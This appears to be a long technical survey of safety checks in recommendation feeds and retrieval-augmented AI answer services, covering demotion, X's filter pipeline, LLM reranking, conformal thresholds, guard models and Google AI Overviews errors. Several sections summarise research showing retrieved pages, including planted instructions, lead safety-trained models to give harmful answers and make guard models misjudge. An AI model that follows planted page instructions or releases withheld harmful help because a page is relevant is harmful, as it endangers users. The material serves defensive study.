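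In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the normal feed contained less of it than usual. This objection weakens the finding as a defence of Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but it also supports demotion, because it implies that ranking changes can noticeably reduce misinformation. A team that simply switched to chronological order would lose those protections along with the bias towards engagement.

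*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested demotion more directly. A browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that were hostile to political opponents or opposed democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The effects were small, but the feeds had changed for only ten days and the demoted posts were still available further down. Together, the experiments support demoting specific harmful material more strongly than they support abandoning engagement ranking.

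### Borderline material and the case for demotion

YouTube tried this on a large scale. In January 2019 it announced, in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting false miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. It estimated that such videos made up less than 1% of those on the site, and people could still find them through search or subscriptions. Human raters judged sample videos against written guidelines, and YouTube used their ratings to train a classifier to recognise others.

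In December 2019 YouTube said that Americans' viewing of such videos, when recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to, had fallen by an average of 70%. YouTube had defined the category and measured the result itself. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tracked recommendations from outside the company for 15 months. They found that conspiracy videos became much rarer in the spring of 2019 and then partly returned, ending about 40% below their earlier level. YouTube's figure covers viewing and the study's covers recommendations, but both point to a real reduction.

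Videos like these are the main reason to use demotion instead of removal. About seven in ten health videos that a classifier scores at 0.30 will be harmless. Removing them all would silence many harmless speakers, whereas demotion reduces their audience but leaves their videos available to anyone who looks for them. Demotion also means that a company doesn't have to decide whether a lawful claim is true enough to stay online.

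Critics reply that demotion has the same drawbacks as exclusion from recommendations, since few people find the video and its author may never learn why. X began to address this in August 2026 with a page called Under the Hood. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that users who have posted at least ten times in a month can download totals of the labels applied to their account and posts. But a low score can also result from thousands of separate predictions about individual viewers, which no list of labels would reveal. Because demotion is silent, the platform itself can also miss faults, as happened when demotions at Facebook stopped working.

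A more serious weakness for safety is that engagement can outweigh the penalty. The items most likely to overcome a demotion are the ones people most want to watch, and for self-harm or extremist material, those people may also be the most at risk. Raising λ for everyone would also bury many doubtful but harmless items. It is usually better to combine a gradual penalty for middling harm estimates with a cut-off for high ones. For instance, a team might subtract a penalty for estimates up to 0.8 and exclude anything higher, regardless of predicted engagement.

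## Checking and reordering the ranked list before it is shown

Penalties and cut-offs in the ranking score apply to each item separately and have to run on every candidate. Once the system has sorted the candidates, only a short list is left, so it can run slower checks and compare the items with one another. But if it removes an item at this point, there are few others left to replace it.

### How X orders its checks

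codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the code that X released in January 2026, describes ten filters that run before scoring. Among other things, they remove duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. These filters take little computation because they mostly look up simple facts. None of them checks whether a post is harmful, although removing posts from blocked accounts does help protect people from harassers.

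The ranking model then scores the remaining posts, and the system keeps those with the highest scores. Only after this selection does a separate visibility service check the posts, and the system removes any that the service rejects, for example as spam or gore. X's May documentation gives the same order but no numbers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, finds that X shows only 35 of the 50 posts it selects.

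This general arrangement predates the 2026 code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found filters both before and after ranking in the company's 2025 release, where the pipeline began with about 1,700 posts.

With a late check, a system that gathers 3,000 candidates needs to look up only 50 of them in the visibility service. However, the ranking model takes time to score posts that the system can't show, and those posts take up places among the 50.

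The team also has to decide what happens when the service doesn't answer. The filter code quoted in skills.sh's *x algo filters* keeps any post that has no reason for removal attached. If an outage also left the reason blank, the filter would keep every harmful post too, unless some other part of the system caught them. The opposite rule, removing every post without a clear verdict, would empty the feed during an outage. A reasonable compromise is to remove only unchecked posts from strangers and fill the feed with posts from accounts the viewer follows.

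### Filling the gaps

The 15 spare posts at X are for backfill. They cover an average loss of 30%, because 70% of 50 is 35.

The margin is comfortable when the check removes well under 30% of posts. If each of the 50 posts has an independent 20% chance of removal, about 3% of requests end up with fewer than 35 posts. At a 30% chance, about 43% do. A viewer whose candidates come from a harmful cluster may lose 60% of them and get about 20 posts.

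In practice, the losses are connected because when X removes a post, replies that depend on it can disappear too. Another filter keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation, and the same 15 spares must also cover the posts it removes.

Posts that replace removed ones also need checking. Suppose 10% of posts are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them and never removes a harmless one. If a system checks only the first 35 posts, it removes 3.15 harmful ones on average and misses 0.35. If it then fills the gaps with unchecked posts, it adds about 0.32 harmful ones, for a total of 0.67. If it instead checks all 50 posts first, as X does, the 35 it shows contain about 0.38 harmful ones.

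Sometimes the best choice is to leave gaps unfilled. A feed with 20 posts looks much like one with 35, because the viewer can load more. An empty place is more noticeable on a shopping page with a fixed row of six products, so the team has more reason to select spare products.

### Stricter rules for posts from strangers

X's visibility service applies one set of rules to posts from accounts the viewer follows and a stricter set to everything else. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks. A post can therefore appear in a follower's feed but not in a stranger's.

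Some of the additional checks use classifiers tuned to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false positives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are spam. An ordinary threshold might catch 14 of them and wrongly remove five harmless posts, while a sensitive one catches 19 and wrongly removes 49. The sensitive threshold is acceptable for strangers' posts, because the viewer didn't ask for those 49 specifically and other posts can replace them. If one of them came from a friend, the viewer would lose something they had asked to see.

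Similarly, according to X's *Our approach to recommendations*, the company tries not to recommend posts that break its rules but stay up because they are in the public interest. The visibility service can also put a post behind a warning that the viewer taps to open, which suits graphic news footage better than removal.

However, following an account isn't evidence that its posts are safe. If a scammer takes over an account with 100,000 followers, the looser rules for followed accounts apply to the people most likely to trust it. A teenager drawn to extreme dieting may follow several accounts that promote it. So a platform should relax only the rules whose main drawback is false positives, such as sensitive spam filters, and keep its rules on severe harm the same for everyone.

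### Reusing a scored list

After a request, X stores up to 750 of the scored posts for 180 seconds. If the viewer refreshes within that time and at least 500 are still available, the system skips retrieval and scoring and selects from the stored posts. It can reuse the scores because the ranking model scores each post independently of the others.

The visibility check covered only the 50 posts selected on the first request, so most of the stored posts have never been through it, and it has to run again on each refresh. X could easily do this because the check comes after selection, but neither the blogger's account nor X's May documentation shows whether it does. Any team that adds a cache should test whether the check reruns, for example by marking a stored post as rejected and then refreshing.

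Stored verdicts would be a smaller problem than a retrieval index that the platform rebuilds once a day, because the index can be out of date for far longer. If a post draws 60,000 views an hour, a verdict that is three minutes out of date allows about 3,000 more views, which matters for a video inciting violence.

A cap on repeated topics also needs an up-to-date count on each refresh, even when the individual scores don't change.

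### Reducing repetition

X already has a rule for repetition, but it applies to authors instead of topics. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula

factor = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by the same author higher up the list.

A safety team could apply the same formula to a topic. Suppose five dieting videos in a feed score 0.80 and many other videos score 0.45. The dieting videos would normally take the first five places, but the formula changes their scores to 0.80, 0.50, 0.35, 0.275 and about 0.24, so only two stay ahead of the other videos. This is gentler than a strict cap, but it fails when a viewer's other candidates score very low. If they all score 0.15, the dieting videos still fill the top five places, because the formula never reduces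 their scores below 0.20.

Later steps can also undo a demotion. After ranking, X classifies posts by whether advertisers would accept them next to an ad, and can then rearrange the feed to place ads beside suitable posts. This might raise a post that the reranker had moved down, though a removed post stays out as long as later steps only reorder the list. A team therefore has to check the order users receive to find out whether a demotion worked.

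### Moving harmful videos to the end with a language model

A short list also makes it practical to use a language model as a reranker. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, tested a method in which the model compares two videos at a time for harmfulness. The more harmful one gets a point, unless neither is harmful. The program then sorts the list by points, with the fewest first.

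Suppose the list contains a cooking video, a clickbait video and a video encouraging self-harm. When the videos are compared in pairs, the clickbait video gets a point against the cooking video, and the self-harm video gets a point against each of the others. The totals are 0 for the cooking video, 1 for the clickbait video and 2 for the self-harm video, and the list is shown in that order, from lowest to highest.

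The method uses two questions for each pair, one for each order, so the number of questions grows quickly as the list gets longer. A list of 20 videos has 190 pairs and needs 380 questions. X's 50 selected posts would need 2,450.

Oak and colleagues randomly drew lists of 20 from a collection of labelled YouTube videos. They made 100 lists at each of five proportions of harmful videos, from 10% to 50%. The harms ranged from clickbait to hate and physical danger. The researchers mainly used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and gave it only text. They scored each order from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best), with about half the weight on the first place, a quarter on the second, and so on.

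When the prompt included a definition of harm, reranking raised the score from about 0.87 to 0.95 on lists with 10% harmful videos, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 on lists with 50%. Two commercial moderation classifiers did worse. Oak and colleagues emphasise that the gain is larger when more of the list is harmful, but a list with only two harmful videos has less room for improvement because even a random order scores about 0.87. Reranking achieved about 60% of the largest possible improvement on the lists with 10% harmful videos and 49% on the lists with 50%.

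Results depended heavily on the model. The small open model Mistral 7B scored about 10% below GPT-3.5 on average, and Llama 2 did worse than OpenAI's moderation classifier. On a separate set of hate speech posts, the new method did only slightly better than the classifiers.

Because the researchers assembled the lists at random, the test can't measure how much relevance a real user would lose. Reordering also leaves all the harmful videos on the list, so someone who keeps scrolling will reach them.

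The method uses no information about the viewer, so the platform could judge harm much earlier. It could ask a language model to rate each video once at upload and store the result. This would take one question per video instead of hundreds per list. The stored rating might be less accurate than a direct comparison, but candidate generation and ranking could also use it.

### Personalised reranking can promote harmful videos

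A judgement that depends on what the viewer has just watched has to wait until the request arrives. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a viewer's last ten YouTube videos and asked them to reorder the 30 recommendations YouTube had offered next. They used 9,848 of these sessions, built from the viewing histories of 97 American adults, and focused on sessions with right-leaning videos because the others contained too little problematic material.

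One prompt's only instruction was to match the viewer's history well. A second added instructions to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme political videos down. The table gives the probability that a problematic video ranks above one that isn't, so 0.50 means neither kind tends to rank higher.

| Order | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
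| YouTube's own | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Personalised | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Personalised, with the added constraints | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

On two of the three models, personalisation alone moved problematic videos up. Their share of the top five places, weighted towards the higher places, rose from 20% to 35%. With the constraints, their share was between 10% and 15% on all three models.

This seems to come more from matching the viewer's history closely than from anything specific to language models. A simpler method, which ranked videos by how close their vectors were to those of the viewer's recent videos, did even worse, at 0.68. But the simpler method can't follow an instruction to avoid extreme material.

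The constraints removed most of the gain in relevance. The researchers found the recommendation most similar to what the person watched next and measured how often it ranked above another video. The constraints lowered this probability by 0.07 to 0.09 compared with pure personalisation, to between 0.51 and 0.55, which was still above the 0.50 for YouTube's own order. But YouTube doesn't rank by similarity, so this comparison doesn't show that users would prefer the new lists.

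Ghasemian and colleagues couldn't determine why GPT-5.6 Sol didn't promote problematic videos. In a related test with an explicitly partisan prompt, the model refused 590 of 600 requests, so its built-in restrictions may also have affected its response to the ordinary prompt. Those restrictions could change in the next version, so a team should repeat its harm tests whenever it switches models. The team also needs a fallback order for when the model refuses and returns no list. That order should already include the ranking stage's harm penalty.

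The harm labels were rough. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the rerankers, labelled the videos, and human judgements confirmed only 62% of those it called problematic. The two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other before a third person settled their differences. The large differences between prompts are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Neither study showed its reordered lists to users, but Piccardi and colleagues did. They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds, which slightly changed how those people felt about the other party. The extension rearranged posts that X had already chosen, so even a change at the very end of the pipeline can affect people. But the experiment did not measure how reranking would affect self-harm or fraud.

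### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In all these experiments, the researchers measured how much harmful material remained after reordering, but they couldn't guarantee a limit in advance. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* describes how to do this with conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to set a threshold that keeps an average error below a chosen limit.

The system gives each video a score, such as the predicted probability that the user won't flag it, and removes videos below a threshold λ. To choose λ, a team takes data from n users that it kept out of training. For each possible threshold, it works out what share of each user's remaining list the user had flagged, and averages these shares to get R(λ). It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

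n / (n + 1) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest average share of flagged videos the team will accept. The second term is a safety margin. It allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything on the list.

With a limit of 5% and 99 held-out users, the average flagged share can be at most about 4.04%. With 999 users, it can be up to 4.9%, because one additional user has less effect on the average. With fewer than 19 users, no threshold qualifies, because the safety margin alone is more than 5%.

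The method works with any ranking model without retraining. It requires new users to resemble the held-out ones, so the team has to recalculate the threshold as behaviour changes. Its guarantee, like the fairness guarantee for candidate pools, covers only the average, so a 5% limit still allows one user in 20 to get a list of only flagged videos. Dividing a single limit between two stages takes a further calculation.

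### When a stricter threshold makes the list worse

Removing videos that score below a threshold may leave nothing to show. The paper proves this with an example of four videos, where D has a score of 5, and A, B and C each have a score of 1. Suppose the user flags only D, and the limit on flagged videos is 10% of the list. If the system keeps all four videos, 25% of the list is flagged. At a threshold of 2, only D is left, so the share is 100%. The system can meet the limit only by setting the threshold above 5, which empties the list.

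The guarantee also assumes that raising the threshold never raises the risk, but in this example the flagged share rises from 25% to 100%. The paper argues that removing videos can't increase the flagged share, but that is true only of the number of flagged videos. In a simpler case, one flagged video scores 0.9 and one unflagged video scores 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes the unflagged video, so the flagged share rises from 50% to 100%.

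A footnote in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* suggests replacing the risk at each threshold with the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. In the case with two videos, the adjusted risk is 100% at a threshold of 0.5, 100% at 0.7, and zero above 0.9, where the list is empty. The adjusted risk can no longer rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the guarantee holds again. But the adjustment may force the team to choose a stricter threshold and show fewer videos. In this case, any risk limit below 100% leaves the user with no videos.

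A team could instead divide the number of flagged videos by a fixed number of places. With two places, the risk in the same example is 50% at both 0.5 and 0.7, and then zero. This works if the system leaves the places of removed videos empty. If it backfills them, removing a harmless video could bring a flagged one onto the list and raise the risk. This can happen when the filter and the ranker use different scores, which the paper allows. The footnote's remedy works in that case too.

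It is worth plotting the flagged share against the threshold on held-out data before relying on the guarantee. If the curve rises anywhere, the team needs the adjustment.

### Replacing videos instead of removing them

The paper fills gaps in short lists with videos the user has already been shown and did not flag. This keeps the guarantee only if users don't flag those videos the second time, but in the Kuaishou data they flagged about 0.11% of repeated videos. Users had skipped most of these immediately on the first showing, so the lack of a flag did not show that they found the videos acceptable. The solution is to reuse only videos the user watched for more than a minimum share of their length.

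The researchers tested removal and replacement on lists of up to 20 videos, with data from 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos. They ran the main test ten times. On average, both methods kept flagged videos at or below the chosen limit, so the problem with the flagged share didn't break the guarantee here. Removal often cut more videos than necessary, and ranking quality fell sharply as the lists shrank. Replacement preserved more of the quality, but users still didn't see some new videos they would have liked.

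When the researchers dropped the requirement that users had already watched part of a video, the flagged share exceeded the limit. Requiring any viewing time at all brought it back within the limit. Requiring a full viewing also worked but left fewer replacements, so the lists became shorter again. New users have no viewing history, so the paper suggests asking them to choose some videos.

Models trained on flags as well as positive feedback needed more replacements than models that ignored flags. The researchers attribute this to the small number of flags. About 60% of the users flagged at most one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, which gives a model little to learn from. Users who flagged more often also strongly influenced the common threshold, so the system probably removed more than it needed to for everyone else.

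### What a flag measures

Flags in the Kuaishou data, like the predicted reports in X's ranking score, reflect what people don't want to see, which the researchers distinguish from harm. Flagged and unflagged videos had similar viewing times, so a longer viewing time doesn't show that a video was welcome or safe. A guarantee that no more than 1% of a list will be flagged helps give users control over their feeds, but it sets no limit on how many of the videos are harmful.

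The same calculation can use moderators' judgements instead of flags, because it works with any error measured on a scale from zero to one. Labelling 20 videos for each of 999 users would take 19,980 judgements. The team could then limit the average share of videos that moderators consider harmful, with the same adjustment if a stricter threshold raises that share.

This becomes impractical for rare harms. If a platform wants no more than 0.1% of the average list to be harmful, the safety margin for 999 users uses up the whole allowance, so a threshold would qualify only if moderators found no harmful videos on any of the 999 remaining lists. With 9,999 users, the average could be about 0.09%, but the team would need almost 200,000 judgements. Even 0.1% would be far too high a limit for child abuse images, because someone who sees 1,000 items a week would come across one every week on average.

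## Checking answers generated from retrieved documents

In an AI answer service, the top documents in the reranked list go to a language model instead of the user. The model can repeat harmful content from a document or produce harmful content from acceptable documents, and these two cases need different checks.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an answer service whether they can take a certain painkiller with their blood pressure tablets. The service turns the question into one or more search queries. After retrieval and reranking, a program cuts the best pages into passages and keeps only a few, because long texts make the model slower and more expensive to run. The model receives the question and the passages and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In some services, known as search agents, the model can run more searches before it answers.

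A safety check can work at four points along this path:

| Check point | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Open requests for dangerous help | Bad intent behind an ordinary question; bad pages; the model's mistakes |
| Retrieved documents | Dangerous, unreliable or private pages | Anything the model adds or gets wrong |
| Model | Harmful requests, judged with the documents in view | False pages that look credible |
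| Output | Harmful text from any source; claims the documents don't support | Facts that retrieval missed; errors the documents share |

The check at the model consists of safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and any instructions the service adds to the question. Checks on the query, the documents and the output often use a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

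### When a safe model repeats harmful documents

A good retriever finds what the user asks for, including harmful material. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested six retrievers on 520 harmful requests. For each request, they added one machine-written harmful passage to a large collection of Wikipedia text. LLM2Vec ranked the matching passage first for 61% of the requests, compared with 16% for DPR, an older retriever that was also worse at answering ordinary questions. LLM2Vec was built on a language model with safety training, but that training made little difference, probably because it teaches a model to refuse and a retriever never writes a reply.

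The researchers then gave the retrieved passages to Llama 3 8B, a model that normally refuses harmful requests. With ten passages, 67% of its answers were harmful. Retrievers may favour machine-written text, so they could return fewer harmful passages on the real web.

Harmful answers can also come from respectable sources. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received either no documents, a set that included the page with the answer, related pages without the answer, or random pages. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, and therefore harmful, answer.

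| Model | No documents | Page with the answer | Related pages only | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Excluding these pages from the index would be a mistake, because an encyclopedia article about a weapon is useful to students and journalists. The low rates with random pages aren't evidence of safety, because the models often refused only because the pages didn't contain the answer. They might well have complied with better search results.

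A harmless question can also lead to a bad page. For *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 ordinary questions and added one unreliable page to the real search results for each. The added pages contained misinformation, hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice or planted instructions to the model. Across 17 models and several ways of searching, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, which received a single set of results, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could search again. Misinformation was the hardest problem for the models.

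These rates apply only when a bad page is among the results, and the researchers kept only questions that a weaker model had already failed. But bad pages are not rare. In a separate sample of 8,933 highly ranked results, 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. Turning on search for 1,000 health questions changed one model's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. A query check can't prevent this, because there is nothing wrong with the questions.

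### When the documents are harmless

Removing every harmful document would still leave some harmful answers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraphs raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained an unsafe paragraph, according to two language models acting as judges. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones. Its overall rate was 9.2%, and safe sets accounted for 0.947 × 7.9 ≈ 7.5 percentage points of that because they were so much more common. A filter that caught every unsafe paragraph would therefore have left about four fifths of the unsafe answers in place.

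Some of these answers put harmless facts to a harmful use. One model, given a text about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles, produced advice on evading pursuit. Other answers drew on information from the model's training, even though it was instructed to use only the documents. The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents. Gemma 7B seemed to become safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions in another test, so it may simply have been bad at using documents.

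Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results partly disagree with those of An and colleagues. When guard models judged the answers for harm, only Qwen did clearly worse with related pages that lacked the answer than with no documents. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the requested information and then supplied it anyway. The results may differ because the studies used different standards for harmless documents. An and colleagues relied on judges who could overlook a paragraph with part of the answer, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the page that contained the answer.

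Retrieved web pages can make a model more willing to help with a harmful request, even when they oppose the harmful act. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests, ranging from pages that opposed the act to pages that helped with it. A language model scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help). Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with a page on an unrelated topic, 2.25 with a page opposing the act and 2.91 with the most helpful kind of page. In one example, a model refused to write a bomb threat until it received a page that told fire wardens how to evacuate a building and report incidents.

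This probably happens because a relevant page prompts the model to use knowledge it would otherwise withhold. The effect varies a good deal between models. Nawal and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, as did Indira Saravanan and Fraser. In both studies, harmless but relevant pages made Qwen much worse and changed the other two only slightly. Among the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested, the average score rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are now old, so a team should test its current model with documents in place.

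The order of steps also affects the score. Averaged over all the relevant pages, the score was 2.66 when a model received the harmful request before fetching the page, and 2.44 when it fetched the page first. The score may be higher in the first case because a model is less likely to refuse a request it has begun to act on. A search service needs the question before it can search, but a separate program can do the searching and pass the text to the model. In the experiment, supplying the page text directly gave a score of 2.47.

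Improving search doesn't stop models from becoming less safe when they can use it. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models still became less safe with an improved retriever, whose top five results included 49.7% of the relevant documents, up from 16.8%.

### Comparing the check points

Few published experiments run the same check at several points and compare the results. Nawal and colleagues come closest. They ran one guard model, Llama Guard 3, on 577 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a related page. They then replaced each harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page and list its main points.

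| What the guard received | Flagged, harmful request | Flagged, neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1% | 0% |
| Page alone | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Request and page together | 86.1% | 35.0% |

The query check does best in the middle column, but every request in that test was openly harmful, which gave it an advantage. It caught nothing when the requests looked innocent, even though the pages were the same. Giving the guard both texts didn't combine their strengths, because its verdict depended mostly on the request. The guard flagged almost none of 488 harmless pairs in any of the three arrangements, so the high rates don't come from flagging everything.

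In a separate test, the same guard checked the finished answers. It reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1%, catching about 89% of them. It wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of the harmless answers, compared with 7% to 9% when the models answered without retrieval. All of these answers were replies to harmful requests, so the false positive rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, and a team would have to measure it separately.

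Dong and colleagues found that reminding the model some websites might be unreliable barely helped. A separate filter on the search results roughly halved the share of unsafe answers, even though it recognised only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. The filter used GPT-4.1 mini, which had given unsafe answers in 90.5% of its own tests. The model could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, but failed to act on this while writing an answer. This is a good reason to run a separate document check instead of adding more warnings to the model's instructions.

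Guard models can also get worse when they see the retrieved text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions and on answers to them. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on questions and 8.4% of those on answers. Of the changed verdicts on questions, 72% went from right to wrong, and a single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

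A guard that looks for harmful content should receive the question and the answer without the retrieved passages. But a check on whether the sources support each claim needs those passages, so it makes sense to run the two as separate output checks.

### Missing sources and missing warnings

Suppose retrieval finds five accurate pages about a painkiller but misses the one that warns against taking it with blood pressure tablets. The model writes that most adults can safely take the usual dose. Every claim has a source, and a guard flags nothing harmful. Even if an output check detects that no passage mentions the tablets, it can only block the answer or trigger another search. It can't add the warning, because the page containing it never reached the model.

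Some systems do search again. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a design with a document filter, a reranker that scores trustworthiness, and a panel of language models that judge the remaining documents. If their judgments differ, the system runs one more search. But if all the models receive the same five incomplete pages, they may all give the same incomplete answer.

Another option is to require more searches from the start. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1 mini search nine times instead of three, unsafe answers fell from about 50% to 37%. The extra results reduced the influence of one bad page, but An and colleagues found that extra passages made models more likely to answer harmful questions. A service should therefore check for openly harmful requests before it gathers more evidence.

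A document filter can remove a warning that retrieval has found. A poison centre's page on painkiller overdoses shares many words with a page that encourages self-harm. If the filter drops the poison centre's page, the model may have only shopping pages and forum posts to work from. In an audit by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 60 of 320 pages (18.8%) that opposed a harmful act and missed about 61% of the pages that most directly helped with one. In the comparison of check points, it flagged 37% of the opposing pages, although the two sets of pages were nearly the same size. The result probably depends heavily on how the page is passed to the guard.

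A filter that labels whether a page warns about a harm or explains how to cause it would be more useful than one that labels only the page's subject. It could keep the warnings and remove the instructions. Warnings can still make some models more willing to help with a harmful request, so the service should refuse openly harmful requests before it searches. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together should still be shown a poison centre's advice.

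A reranker can also judge documents by comparing them with one another. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes methods that rank suspicious documents too low to be passed to the model. A page that contradicts nine others is easy to spot this way, but if those nine copied the same false claim, the correct page will look suspicious.

### The delay from checking streamed text

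Answer services often stream text to the user while the model is still writing. This leaves little time for an output check. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. If the check runs only after the whole answer is written, the user sees nothing for 8.2 seconds.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence while the model writes the next one. With sentences of 20 tokens, the user can start reading after 0.6 seconds (0.4 to write the first sentence and 0.2 to check it), though the complete answer still takes about 8.2 seconds.

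Checking every token could shorten the first wait further, but the guard has to judge fragments. "Stop taking your tablets" is dangerous advice by itself and sensible if the sentence continues "only if your doctor tells you to". The guard must also keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this with the ratio

ρ = guard's time per decision / model's time per token

If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the guard takes 10, ρ is 0.5 and each verdict arrives before the next token. If the guard takes 30 milliseconds, ρ is 1.5. A service that holds back unchecked text then has to slow to the guard's speed, so the 400-token answer takes about 12 seconds instead of 8.

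Repeated checks also use more computing power. To judge each new sentence in context, an ordinary guard has to reread everything before it. For a 20-sentence answer, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sentences instead of 20. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that avoids this by processing only the newest token at each step. Its developers trained it on 29,000 exchanges, with a harm label for every token, to recognise a harmful answer early.

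Any streaming check can release a sentence that becomes harmful only when combined with a later one. The service can then stop the answer or add a correction, but the user may already have read the sentence. For a question about medicine doses, making the user wait for a check of the whole answer is worthwhile.

### Wrong advice in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above its search results. Soon after their American launch in 2024, one suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly anyone had asked that question before, and almost no serious page discussed it. The system had found a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. In both cases the model repeated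 a bad source, but Google said that in a small number of other cases the system had misread a web page.

The company listed some of the changes it made. It didn't assign them to stages, but the descriptions suggest where most of them belong:

| Change | Check point |
|---|---|
| Detect nonsensical queries and show no summary for them | Query |
| Refine the rules for when health queries get a summary | Query |
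| Limit the use of satire and humour | Retrieved documents |
| Limit user-generated content where it could give misleading advice | Retrieved documents |
| Remove summaries that break content policies | Output, after publication |

The only measures Google mentioned for misread pages were improving its algorithms and removing individual answers. It said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. That figure includes only violations Google recognised, and false medical advice is easy to miss when it sounds reasonable.

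In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that a Google AI summary had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A charity director said that following this advice could leave patients too unwell for treatment, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*. Another summary wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources. If the sources were reputable, a filter against unreliable sites would not have prevented the errors, which more likely arose when the system selected passages or wrote the text. Repeating a search could also produce a different summary from different sources, so a single test of a query is weak evidence of how the system handles it.

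Google then stopped showing summaries for two queries about the normal range of liver test results, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed. This was a change at the query stage. PrimeTel's *Google retreats on AI health summaries following accuracy alarm*, a news item from a telecoms company, said that slightly reworded queries still produced the disputed summaries for some time, as would be expected if Google had blocked only the exact wording. Google told the newspaper that it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Google gave no public account of any change to the documents, the model or the output check.

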